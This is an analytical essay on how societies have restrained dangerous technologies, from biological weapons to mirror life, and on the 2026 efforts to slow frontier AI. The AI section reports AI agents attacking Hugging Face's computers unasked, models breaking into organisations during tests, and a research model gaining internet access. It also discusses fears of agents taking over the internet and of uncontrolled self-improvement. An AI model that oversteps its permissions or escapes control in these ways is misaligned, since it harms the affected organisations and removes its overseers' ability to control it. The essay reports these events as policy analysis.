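The United States began developing biological weapons during the Second World War. By the late 1960s it had factories and stockpiles, and field trials over the Pacific had suggested that aircraft could spread germs over a very large area. President Nixon ended the programme in November 1969. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised the government, argued that a country with nuclear weapons had nothing to gain by showing poorer countries how to make a cheap substitute for them.

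The decision deprived the army of a weapon it had spent more than twenty-five years developing, but the United States could still deter an attack because it could retaliate with nuclear weapons. The decision also required very little agreement, because one president could end the programme by order, no company depended on it for most of its profits, and the laboratories could switch to defensive research.

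The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972. As the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* notes, it bans the weapons themselves, whereas a 1925 agreement had banned only their use in war. But the negotiators created no inspectorate. A country that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet government signed the convention and then expanded its programme. It set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes and factories, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people and prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use as weapons. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat. American officials didn't believe them but couldn't prove otherwise. Western governments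 learned the scale of the programme only when Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its senior scientists, defected to Britain in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme in 1992.

AI Impacts cites Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons program, as the best example of a government secretly doing something that others widely condemn. Ken Alibek, its former deputy head, later said he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were secretly developing such weapons too. The United States had in fact stopped, but had no convincing way to prove it.

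As far as anyone outside the government knows, the United States nevertheless did not go back to making these weapons when it learned about the Soviet program Biopreparat. It had given them up because it thought itself safer without them, and Soviet cheating did little to change that judgment.

### The recombinant DNA pause

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from one organism to the DNA of another. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to insert DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in rodents, and when colleagues asked what would happen if the altered bacteria escaped, Berg postponed the experiment.

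In July 1974, Paul Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria either new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, or DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer. They could not enforce this, but Berg later wrote that everyone complied. The following February, about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter safeguards for experiments judged riskier. For some experiments, researchers had to use weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside a laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health turned this approach into rules in 1976, and laboratories that broke them could lose their grants.

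The pause delayed some of biologists' most exciting experiments by less than a year. It is a good example of restraint before any harm had occurred, but the scientists only suspected a danger and never intended to stop the research for good. As years passed without an accident, officials relaxed the rules. A permanent ban in 1974 would have been a serious mistake: Genentech, founded in 1976, had engineered bacteria to make human insulin by 1978, and the drug went on sale in 1982.

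The organisers of the Asilomar conference concentrated on accidents and left biological weapons off the agenda. At about the same time, the Soviet government was secretly setting up institutes to use the new methods to develop such weapons, which scientists could not prevent by pausing their own experiments.

### The hydrogen bomb

After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, American officials began to debate whether to build a much more powerful hydrogen bomb. The Atomic Energy Commission consulted its scientific advisory committee, chaired by Robert Oppenheimer. All eight members who met that October opposed an urgent programme to build the hydrogen bomb.

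The advisers gave moral and practical reasons for opposing the hydrogen bomb. Six wrote that nobody should ever produce such a bomb, because its power had no natural limit and using it would mean killing civilians on a vast scale. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi called it "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". The advisers also doubted that the existing design would work, and thought the United States could answer a Soviet hydrogen bomb with its growing stock of atomic bombs. Producing tritium for the hydrogen bomb would take up reactor capacity that could otherwise make plutonium for atomic bombs.

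Fermi and Rabi proposed inviting other countries to join a pledge not to develop the hydrogen bomb. They noted that other countries could probably detect a test without sending inspectors. The proposal therefore had some of the verification that the biological weapons treaty lacked, though it couldn't have exposed research that stopped short of a test.

The Atomic Energy Commission's members opposed building the hydrogen bomb by three votes to two, but the decision was President Truman's. Military leaders and some members of Congress pressed him to go ahead, and nobody had asked the Soviet government whether it would refrain from building one. By most accounts, Truman spent only a few minutes on 31 January 1950 with the three officials he had asked for advice, asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, and approved the work when they said yes.

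The first full-scale American thermonuclear device, which used a design from 1951, exploded in November 1952 with almost 700 times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. The Soviet Union tested a much smaller thermonuclear bomb in 1953 and one with the more powerful kind of design in 1955.

Herbert York, who ran an American weapons laboratory in the 1950s, later argued that the United States could have followed the advice safely, because it could have caught up quickly if the Soviet Union had gone ahead. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, wrote that Stalin would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. Both may be right. If so, the United States could have waited, at fairly little risk, to find out whether a halt was possible, but waiting probably wouldn't have produced one while Stalin was alive.

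### Mirror life

Many biological molecules come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a pair of hands. Living things build proteins almost entirely from "left-handed" amino acids and DNA from "right-handed" sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Enzymes and immune systems recognise molecules largely by shape, so they might fail to recognise the bacterium.

In December 2024, a group of scientists warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should create a mirror bacterium. CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir* puts their number at 38. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* summarises the 299-page technical report they published with the warning. A mirror bacterium would start at a disadvantage because it could use fewer nutrients. But the viruses and microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not affect it,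 most antibiotics would probably fail, and it could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants.

Several of the authors had hoped to make mirror organisms. According to Mint's *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ*, the lead author, Kate Adamala, had been one of four principal investigators on a major American grant for mirror-cell research. They gave up scientific ambitions, and possibly some funding, but no industry depended on mirror organisms.

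By late 2026, governments and international bodies had begun to respond to the risks of mirror organisms. In March, a scientific board that advises the UN Secretary-General called the risks "extraordinarily high" and recommended a global forum on how to govern the research. UNESCO's bioethics committee has called for a global moratorium, but no binding worldwide ban exists. In July, the United States adopted a policy against funding dangerous biological research. Wain-Hobson's *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* notes that a footnote extends the policy to the creation of mirror organisms. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* says that institutions that break the rules can lose federal support for up to five years. Losing that support is a serious threat to a university, but a privately funded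 laboratory could ignore it.

The danger also remains a forecast, because nobody can confirm how a mirror bacterium would behave in the wild without making one. The scientists estimated in 2024 that making one was at least a decade away, and *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) puts it at ten to 30 years. The moratorium has held so far, as the Mint column says, but nobody could have made a mirror bacterium in that time anyway.

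The moratorium will become harder to keep as the steps needed to make a mirror cell get easier. Mirror-image molecules make durable drugs because the body is slow to break them down, and more than 20 approved medicines contain at least one "right-handed" amino acid. In 2026, researchers at the University of Minnesota assembled a synthetic cell from non-living parts that could copy its genome and divide for a few generations. It was not a mirror cell, but similar methods might help somebody make one.

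Scientists disagree about where along this path to draw the line. The Straits Times article, by co-hosts of a meeting on mirror life in Singapore that September, recommends increasing scrutiny as research gets closer to a self-replicating organism. A RAND report, summarised in Homeland Security News Wire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, casts more doubt on rules that adapt along the way, because there may be few reliable warning signs. It recommends reaching an understanding with China and other scientific powers well before anyone is close to creating one. Someone might still go ahead because they reject the warning, think they can contain the organism, or want it as a weapon.

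Scientific norms can also weaken quickly. AI Impacts reports that after the editor of a leading climate journal broke a taboo on geoengineering research, the number of papers on the subject increased more than twentyfold in two years.

### The five cases compared

| | Benefit forgone | Available substitute | Capable actors | Visibility of harm | Ease of checking | Duration of the stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
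| CFCs | Cheap, safe coolants, foams and solvents | Yes, within a few years | A small number of large producers | High after 1985 | Fairly easy, from air samples | Since 1996 in rich countries, 2010 elsewhere |
| Biological weapons | Cheap mass killing | Nuclear weapons, for deterrence | A few states in 1969, many more now | Low; the worst known accident was covered up | Very hard | US: since 1969. USSR: no stop until at least the 1990s |
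| Recombinant DNA | Some months of research | The same work with safeguards | Perhaps dozens of laboratories | None | Hard, though funders had influence | About seven months for most experiments |
| Hydrogen bomb | Far more explosive power | Atomic bombs, for most purposes | Two states | Clear for atomic bombs, predictable for this one | Easy for tests, hard for research | None |
| Mirror life | Mainly scientific knowledge | Mirror molecules without mirror organisms | Nobody yet; a few laboratories may get close | None | Probably hard | About two years |

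Judging by the table, visible harm seems less important than one might expect. Nixon, Berg and the mirror-life scientists all acted before a disaster. Their decisions are some evidence that restraint can come in time, although the recombinant DNA pause was short and mirror life cannot yet be made. The advisers on the hydrogen bomb also saw the danger in advance, but the United States still built it.

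Having few possible builders and a partial substitute also wasn't enough to stop the hydrogen bomb. Only two countries could have built one in the early 1950s, and the advisers thought atomic bombs would meet most American needs. Truman went ahead because he disagreed with them about what it would mean to face a Soviet hydrogen bomb without an American one.

### Whether what was stopped was any use

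Sceptics object that societies give up only technologies that are not worth much. On this view, the great powers kept nuclear weapons because they mattered and gave up biological ones because germs are slow, unpredictable and hard to aim. Mirror organisms are easy to forgo because hardly anyone has a use for them. Even many such cases would not show whether governments would give up a technology they badly wanted.

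Maas replies that the record is misleading because proposals that nobody built leave few traces. Later readers also assume that a cancelled technology could never have worked, and that governments would have raced to build it if they had thought it could. He accepts that officials cancelled some projects because they looked unworkable, too expensive or redundant. He thinks officials seem to have cancelled a few others out of concern about risk, treaty commitments, reputation or public pressure.

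Biological weapons best support Maas's argument. American trials had suggested that they were useful, and the Soviet government thought them useful enough to spend enormous sums on them after promising not to. Sceptics can fairly answer that they were less useful to a country that already had nuclear weapons, as Nixon's advisers thought.

The hydrogen bomb and mirror life support the sceptics. Truman wanted the bomb and had it built, whereas the scientists who renounced mirror life gave up little of commercial value. Recombinant DNA also fits the sceptics' view, since researchers resumed most of the work within months and the technology became an industry. But they had good reason to resume, because the danger looked manageable, so this doesn't show that they would have continued whatever the risk.

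CFCs were clearly useful in 1987, so they refute the simple objection that societies stop only useless technologies. They do fit a narrower version, that societies stop valuable technologies only when they can replace them at a tolerable price. But DuPont had slowed its search for substitutes when regulation looked unlikely, and companies brought them to market once regulation was certain. If governments had waited for good substitutes before acting, they might have waited much longer.

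Stopping a technology can also hide how useful it would have become. AI Impacts argues that nuclear power was getting cheaper as companies built more plants until about 1970, when regulation and public opposition slowed construction and the learning that came with it. Someone who compares the price of nuclear power with that of its rivals today could conclude that it was restrained because it was expensive, when the restraint may have made it expensive. This supports Maas, but only as a possibility. We can't tell from missing records how many valuable technologies people gave up, because the gaps are equally consistent with a large number and with almost none.

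### What recurs, and how far it can be trusted

In each case of restraint, those who stopped could keep most of what they wanted. Households still had refrigerators, the United States still had a nuclear deterrent, and biologists could still work with DNA or mirror molecules. They also had little to fear, at least in the short run, if others continued. Banning CFCs, for example, doesn't make a country easier to invade. Truman, by contrast, believed that the United States would be in danger if only the Soviet Union had the hydrogen bomb.

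Good verification seems to matter most when a country's restraint depends on other countries complying. Air samples revealed illegal CFC production within a few years, while the Soviet biological weapons programme stayed largely hidden for well over a decade. The American decisions on biological weapons and spray cans needed no verification, because each made sense whatever other countries did.

Maas suggests some further conditions, including a long development path with an uncertain reward and no profitable uses along the way, a single institution in control, and public aversion. The early steps towards mirror life already have profitable uses, so it lacks one of these. The Mint column attributes the mirror-life moratorium to five conditions:

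- agreement among scientists that nobody could contain the harm
- no commercial investment in mirror organisms
- a research community small enough to coordinate
- no state that saw them as a way to get ahead
- pioneers who were willing to give up their own work

All five sound helpful, but one case can't show that they were all necessary. Governments ended CFC production, for example, even though investors had money in it.

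Five cases can't settle much more. The table compares only five cases on five conditions, so some condition could easily appear to explain the pattern by luck. If each condition were simply present or absent at random, like a coin toss, a given one would match all five outcomes once in 32 times. The chance that at least one of the five conditions would match is

1 − (31/32)⁵ ≈ 15%

That assumes the cases weren't chosen for their outcomes, but people write about Montreal and Asilomar because they were successes, and about the hydrogen bomb because it was a dramatic failure. A researcher could find five impressive halts whether societies had stopped 5% or 50% of the technologies they both wanted and feared. Bleek's nuclear figures are better evidence about frequency because they include both failures and successes, but they cover only one technology.

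The ozone agreement shows that modern societies can sometimes stop a valuable technology they know to be dangerous. But none of the five cases shows rival states jointly giving up a technology that each considered vital and could not replace.

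## Attempts to slow frontier AI, 2023 to 2026

Some companies that build frontier AI warn the public about its dangers. Anthropic, quoted in Lawfare, says that AI may be one of the most dangerous technologies in human history and calls its decision to build it anyway "a calculated bet". It reasons that if powerful AI is coming regardless, developers who worry about safety should be among the leaders. Attempts to slow AI therefore show what hinders restraint when some developers already acknowledge the danger.

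Experts disagree about how large that danger is, and some think it is slight. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, attributes one sceptical view to the computer scientist Yann LeCun: developers train AI systems to do what people ask, so a system has no more reason to turn on people than a robot vacuum cleaner does. The news site Improve the News summarises a broader objection, that the case for a pause rests on premises that real systems have already disproved. On this view, a pause would also make AI more dangerous, because people learn to defend against misuse by working with the technology. Amodei thinks the risk is real, but he rejects the claim that disaster is inevitable or even probable, and accepts that the sceptics may be right.

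In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) attacked the computers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, without being asked to. This counts against the vacuum-cleaner comparison, but the attack hurt no one and did little economic damage, so it is much weaker evidence about the chance of a catastrophe. AI is still only partly a known danger. Many experts and several leading developers accept that it is dangerous, but the responsible authorities have not agreed on how seriously to take the danger.

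### Two open letters

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The institute asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop. Thousands of people signed, including Elon Musk, who launched the AI company xAI a few months later. No leading company announced a pause, and no government imposed one.

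Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the time well. Models were then too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world, so studying them for signs of danger would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a fair objection to a pause for technical research. But he also says that slowing down now would give the public time to decide how it wants AI used, and at least some of that debate could have started in 2023.

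The institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, called for a prohibition instead of a pause. It said that nobody should develop superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known AI researchers, signed it, but the heads of the leading AI companies did not. The prohibition would have covered only superintelligence, which nobody had yet built. That should have made it easier to accept, since most of the countries that gave up on nuclear weapons did so before launching a programme. But the AI companies already had programmes, and investors valued the companies partly for what they might build next.

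### "Fundamentally untenable"

Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) covered on 26 January, calls the idea of stopping AI, or even substantially slowing it, "fundamentally untenable". It argues that the method for building powerful AI is simple, so if one company refrained, others would build it nearly as fast, and that if every company in the democracies refrained, authoritarian countries would carry on. Amodei could not see how anyone would persuade them to stop, given the technology's economic and military value and the lack of any way to enforce an agreement.

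He also described what he called a trap: AI could earn trillions of dollars a year, and that much money made it hard for even the simplest safety measures to succeed. He runs one of the AI companies, and his argument is close to the general one that modern societies cannot stop a dangerous technology.

The weakest part of Amodei's case is his claim about enforcement. In the same essay, he recommends slowing authoritarian countries down for a few years by denying them advanced chips and the machines that make them, and he writes that export controls on chips mostly seem to work. If so, some means of enforcement exists, though it may not be strong enough to sustain a worldwide halt.

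Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules it sets itself for handling dangerous models, had included a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The version that took effect on 24 February dropped this pledge, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. It could still choose to pause but was no longer obliged to, which made its restraint harder for rivals to count on.

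Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warned that AI systems might soon be able to design their own successors without human help, which researchers call full recursive self-improvement. Quartz (2026) reported that by June the company wanted leading developers and governments to have a coordinated way to slow down or temporarily pause. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, Anthropic cited the agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model and said that all the leading laboratories would have to take part. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* agreed with the warning but argued that Anthropic had understated both the risks and the obstacles to controlling them.

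*Same Song, New Ticker*, on the software blog Tech Trenches, dismisses the June offer as "a pledge that never has to be kept", on the grounds that at least one rival will always refuse. That prediction may prove true, but the dismissal is a little unfair. If the race is a stag hunt, a conditional offer is the right one to make, though it is worth little until each side can find out what the others are doing.

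### What changed by September

In July 2026 employees of AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Amodei used the same phrase for his September essay, in which he wrote that companies must increase their models' capabilities more slowly.

Amodei gives two reasons for changing his mind. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors. The second is the attack on Hugging Face, which he took as a sign that a more capable group of agents with the same faults could do catastrophic damage. He feared that within six to twelve months such a group might be able to take over much of the internet, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

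In January he had written that much stronger action might be justified one day, if better evidence of imminent and concrete danger appeared. About eight months later, he saw what he took to be such evidence and asked for stronger action. This is therefore less of a reversal than it looks, and it is how people ought to respond to warnings.

He proposed three steps. First, each company would give independent evaluators roughly the access an employee has, so they could check whether it kept its safety promises. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. The second may need the government's help, because some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult.

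Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the frontier needed pacing and promised to admit evaluators too. Musk wrote "Dario is right" but, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, then added that research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would do little about either of Amodei's worries, because an unreleased model can still help build its successor, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in one of OpenAI's own tests.

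In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) still doesn't propose a halt, or even a general pause. He calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" for three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes that people can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this.

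Only one of those reasons concerns rivals. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi asks Amodei whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined it. If he would, the obstacle is coordination, and a treaty that held would remove it. If he wouldn't, he thinks stopping isn't worth it, and no treaty would change his mind. Zvi suspects that Amodei wouldn't want the pause. He also complains that Amodei never explains why he believes Anthropic can build AI safely, or how it would find out in time that it couldn't.

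### How much delay a lead can buy

Amodei wants to slow AI development without letting China overtake the United States. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he would protect the American lead by restricting sales of chips and chipmaking equipment, preventing the theft of models, and stopping unauthorised copying of their capabilities. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that he put this lead at rarely more than six to twelve months in his November essay.

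A lead of that size limits how much time the democracies can gain by themselves. Suppose that American companies are L months ahead and slow to a fraction s of their usual pace, while Chinese companies carry on as before. The lead runs out after L/(1 − s) months. By then, the Americans have delayed themselves by

(1 − s) × L/(1 − s) = L

If American companies have a nine-month lead and slow to half their usual pace, the Chinese companies catch up after 18 months, and the Americans have gained nine months of extra time. A smaller slowdown makes the lead last longer, but the total delay is still nine months.

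Amodei hopes for "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. He estimates the American lead at six to twelve months, which isn't enough for that unless chip controls extend it or Chinese companies slow down too. Those companies might slow down somewhat without an agreement, since some of their progress probably comes from studying American models. Zvi also thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei estimates. Still, on Amodei's figures, his plan probably depends on China, and he expects cooperation with China to be the hardest step.

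### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their work twice in the second half of 2026. Each company could end its own pauses without asking anyone.

| | Trigger | What stopped | Duration | What resumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | The attack on Hugging Face | Training of its latest models for release, and its largest planned training run | Two weeks for the first; the large run waited until 28 August | Both |
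| Anthropic, summer | Its models had broken into three organisations during tests | Outside hacking tests, and some higher-risk training | Several weeks for the training | The higher-risk training |
| OpenAI, September | A research model gained limited internet access | Training and testing of its most capable models, and their use with tools | 11 days | Training and internal use, on 1 October |
| Anthropic, November | No incident; a precaution | The main training run for its next model | At least six weeks | Due to begin in January 2027 |

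OpenAI would have lost about 25 days, or 7% of a year, if its two pauses had stopped all its work, which they did not. It mostly used the September pause to repair its defences. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that it restricted internet access and had its own agents look for ways out before it restarted. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that it restarted once it had fixed the weaknesses the agents found and improved its monitoring. Outside evaluators had also found weaknesses in an earlier review. OpenAI told them it had fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

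The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its set limits in internal tests. OpenAI gave up sales, and only OpenAI can decide whether to release the model later. But the decision concerned the release, so OpenAI can still learn from the model without selling it.

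Anthropic's delay applies to pretraining, the long and expensive stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company wanted time to protect the model against theft and make its behaviour more reliable, and would wait longer if necessary. Smaller research projects continued, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Anthropic also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, and was moving more than 100 others.

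Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But he also says agents could take over much of the internet in six to twelve months, and six weeks is only between a ninth and a quarter of that time. Anthropic's rivals have not agreed to wait.

By Carlsmith's rule, a six-week delay is worthwhile for people now alive if it lowers a 20% risk of catastrophe by as little as about 0.07 percentage points. The benefits people lose by waiting therefore don't explain why a company that believes in a risk of that size would wait only six weeks. The company is probably worried about its competitors.

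### Whether anyone can check

Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training schedule or will see when training begins. It adds that the delay wasn't new. Anthropic had already disclosed it on 26 October, among the risks to investors listed in the document it filed before selling shares to the public. Meanwhile, the company released new versions of its models on 22 September and 9 November, though it was holding back some others until it could detect misuse better.

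These are good reasons to doubt that the delay has hurt Anthropic much so far, but not that it happened. Tech Trenches accepts that it did, and a false statement in such a filing could bring legal penalties. Anthropic had also held back one model, Mythos, from February to June. Amodei later wrote that this had probably lost the company a significant part of a lead of several months. This delay was longer than the one in the headlines, and it began the same month Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. The company has therefore shown more restraint than its written policy required, but outsiders can't predict when it will do so again.

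The embedded evaluators are supposed to make it possible to check such claims. Zvi calls the commitment excellent but says neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given evaluators the full access of an employee, partly because both want to protect trade secrets.

Anthropic is also trying out a waiting period. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research meant to make later models more capable. Amodei wants Congress to require every leading company to wait 60 to 90 days. A new model now takes months to build, so a two-week wait makes little difference. It would matter if AI shortened that work to days. A 14-day wait would then allow up to 26 generations of models a year, each helping to build the next, while a 90-day wait would allow four. The longer wait would give people a reasonable chance to study each model before it helped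 to build another.

OpenAI published a different proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day as Amodei's second essay. In it, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that the limits would rise as safety measures and human abilities improved. OpenAI would base the limits partly on how well a model predicts text, and would require developers to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold.

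Like the *Statement on Superintelligence* of a year earlier, the proposal would forbid further progress until certain conditions were met. The statement required scientific consensus and public support, whereas OpenAI has not yet specified who would judge whether a developer's safeguards were adequate. OpenAI also says it would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, but it has not said what evidence would lead it to that decision.

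### Washington and Beijing

Amodei's plan needs both the US and Chinese governments, and neither welcomed it. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump replied that "whoever wins AI wins". Later in September, Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". In China, the state-run Global Times described the plan as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance.

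Both governments did take smaller steps. On 25 September, after Trump met President Xi Jinping, the United States announced a continuing dialogue with China about advanced AI and a channel for the two countries to report AI incidents to each other. Four days later, Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee responsible for safety. The accord is voluntary and cannot be enforced in court.

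Neither agreement slows frontier AI development. The reporting channel could still be useful, because a government that hears about its rival's accidents has more reason to believe the danger is real. For the same reason, the dialogue may do more good by changing beliefs than by producing a treaty soon.

Alberto compares the episode to Oppenheimer's dispute with President Truman over the hydrogen bomb. Truman and Trump were both thinking mainly about what would happen if the other side got there first. But Oppenheimer was advising the government on its weapons programme, so he couldn't stop it once Truman had decided. The AI companies own their models and can stop developing them whenever they like. Trump's refusal to slow down doesn't prevent OpenAI or Anthropic from doing so, but it means he won't make their competitors wait.

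### Money and competitors

The companies have a great deal of money at stake. Anthropic began trading on the stock market on 19 November after raising $81.3 billion in the largest initial public offering in history, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that xAI raised $20 billion to speed up its work. Reuters, citing one source, reported that Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $65 billion a year by the end of July. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026, 77% more than in 2025, much of it on data centres for AI.

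Investors who have paid for growth will expect it. Before the sale, Anthropic warned them that its safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue. So far they don't seem to mind the delay. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% on the morning it publicised the delay, although funds that track a major index also had to buy them that day. Shareholders may be less tolerant of a delay that lasts a year or lets a competitor take Anthropic's customers.

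Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI research, also expressed support for Amodei's September proposal. But Freedom Bunker, a website that reposts other outlets' articles, reports that Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. OpenAI says its September pause came at a "real competitive cost" and that it doesn't know whether its rivals follow comparable standards.

In June, Amodei complained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that legislation moves far too slowly for AI. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he already wanted mandatory testing then. In November, he wrote that only a law could ensure widespread compliance. Brivael Le Pogam, the founder of an AI video company, objects that rules written for companies that can afford large legal teams would protect those companies from newcomers. That risk is real and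 is a reason to examine Anthropic's proposals closely. But the proposed rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, and they would delay Anthropic as well.

Lotz notes that power in Washington will soon shift and that calls there to restrict AI are growing. Most Americans already tell pollsters that AI is moving too fast.

### The five steps applied to AI

A brief pause by one company needs far less than a halt does, as the next table shows.

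| Step | A brief pause by one company | A halt to frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Experts and authorities accept the danger | The company's leaders accept it | Many experts do; governments are divided |
| They judge that stopping is worth its cost | Yes, for days or weeks | No, not even at Anthropic |
| Someone with the authority decides | The company can | No government has |
| Rivals stop too | Not necessary if the pause is short | No |
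| The stop lasts | It isn't meant to | Never tested |

An optimist can argue that restraint has followed quickly once people could see something go wrong. OpenAI stopped some of its most valuable work after an attack that hurt nobody, and Anthropic delayed its next model without any new incident. One chief executive called a substantial slowdown untenable in January and by November was asking for a law to impose one. Britain, by comparison, introduced its first asbestos regulations more than thirty years after the first warnings. If a minor incident can prompt this much change, a serious one short of catastrophe might prompt much more.

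A pessimist can reply that the companies have shown only that they can stop briefly and restart, both at times of their own choosing. No company gave up anything for good. Biologists acted together when they paused recombinant DNA experiments in 1974. The AI companies have not managed a similar joint pause, although far fewer organisations would have to agree.

The pessimist has the stronger argument so far. In 2026, companies held back about as much as they could without falling behind their competitors, which is what one would expect if competition limits restraint. But the record covers less than a year, and no company has yet faced a serious accident or a binding rule. Anthropic has said it will postpone its training run again if its security isn't good enough by January. If it does so while Google and OpenAI keep training, that will be better evidence of restraint than anything the companies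 did in 2026, because by then Anthropic could lose its position by delaying.

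## Giving a government the means to stop a technology

Anthropic can end its training delay whenever it likes, and its rivals don't have to join it. A government can bind every company in its territory if an official or court has the legal power to stop a technology and enough protection from the people who would lose money. Several existing institutions have such powers, which differ in who can use them, who can overrule them, and whether they have ever stopped anything people badly wanted.

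### Who has to prove what

The *burden of proof* determines whether a developer must show safety or an authority must show danger. Companies can sell most products until somebody shows harm. Medicines are the main exception. In 1938, after a liquid medicine containing a poisonous solvent had killed about 100 Americans, Congress required drug companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. But if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) didn't object in time, the company could sell the drug.

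In 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, which was already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA official who reviewed the application, thought the evidence was thin and kept asking for more. Each request restarted the review period. During the review, doctors in Germany and Australia discovered that the drug harmed unborn children. Thalidomide injured roughly 10,000 children worldwide but very few in the United States. Because the burden of proof was on the company, Kelsey could keep a valuable product off the market before anyone knew the main reason to do so. In 1962 Congress strengthened the rule by barring companies from selling a new drug until the FDA had approved it.

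The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is unclear. Suppose that ten of every 100 new products are harmful, and that studies identify half of the harmful products and half of the harmless ones. Five harmful products stay on sale if the authority has to prove danger, while 45 harmless ones stay off the market if the developer has to prove safety. Putting the burden on developers is better only if a harmful product does more than nine times as much damage as a harmless one does good. That is unlikely for a new shampoo, but probably true of a technology that could kill millions of people.

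The EU's chemicals law, in force since 2007, uses both rules. Companies must register safety data before they sell more than a tonne of a chemical a year, but the authorities must show that the risk is unacceptable before they can restrict it. For a list of very dangerous chemicals, the burden is on companies. Use ends on a fixed date unless a company shows that it can control the risk, or that the benefits outweigh it and no suitable alternative exists. In 2016 the European Commission let a company keep selling two lead-based pigments. Sweden sued, and in 2019 an EU court cancelled the permission because the Commission hadn't properly established that there was no substitute.

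### Proving that something has never happened

A drug company can test for rare harm by giving the drug to more people. If n patients take it and none suffers a particular side effect, the true rate p could still be high enough to make that result a 1-in-20 piece of luck:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

A trial with 3,000 patients and no deaths suggests a death rate below about one in 1,000. For a technology that could kill everyone, each year of use is like one patient, so showing that the yearly risk is below one in 1,000 would take 3,000 years of safe use. No developer can provide that record, so a regulator must either refuse approval permanently or accept indirect evidence.

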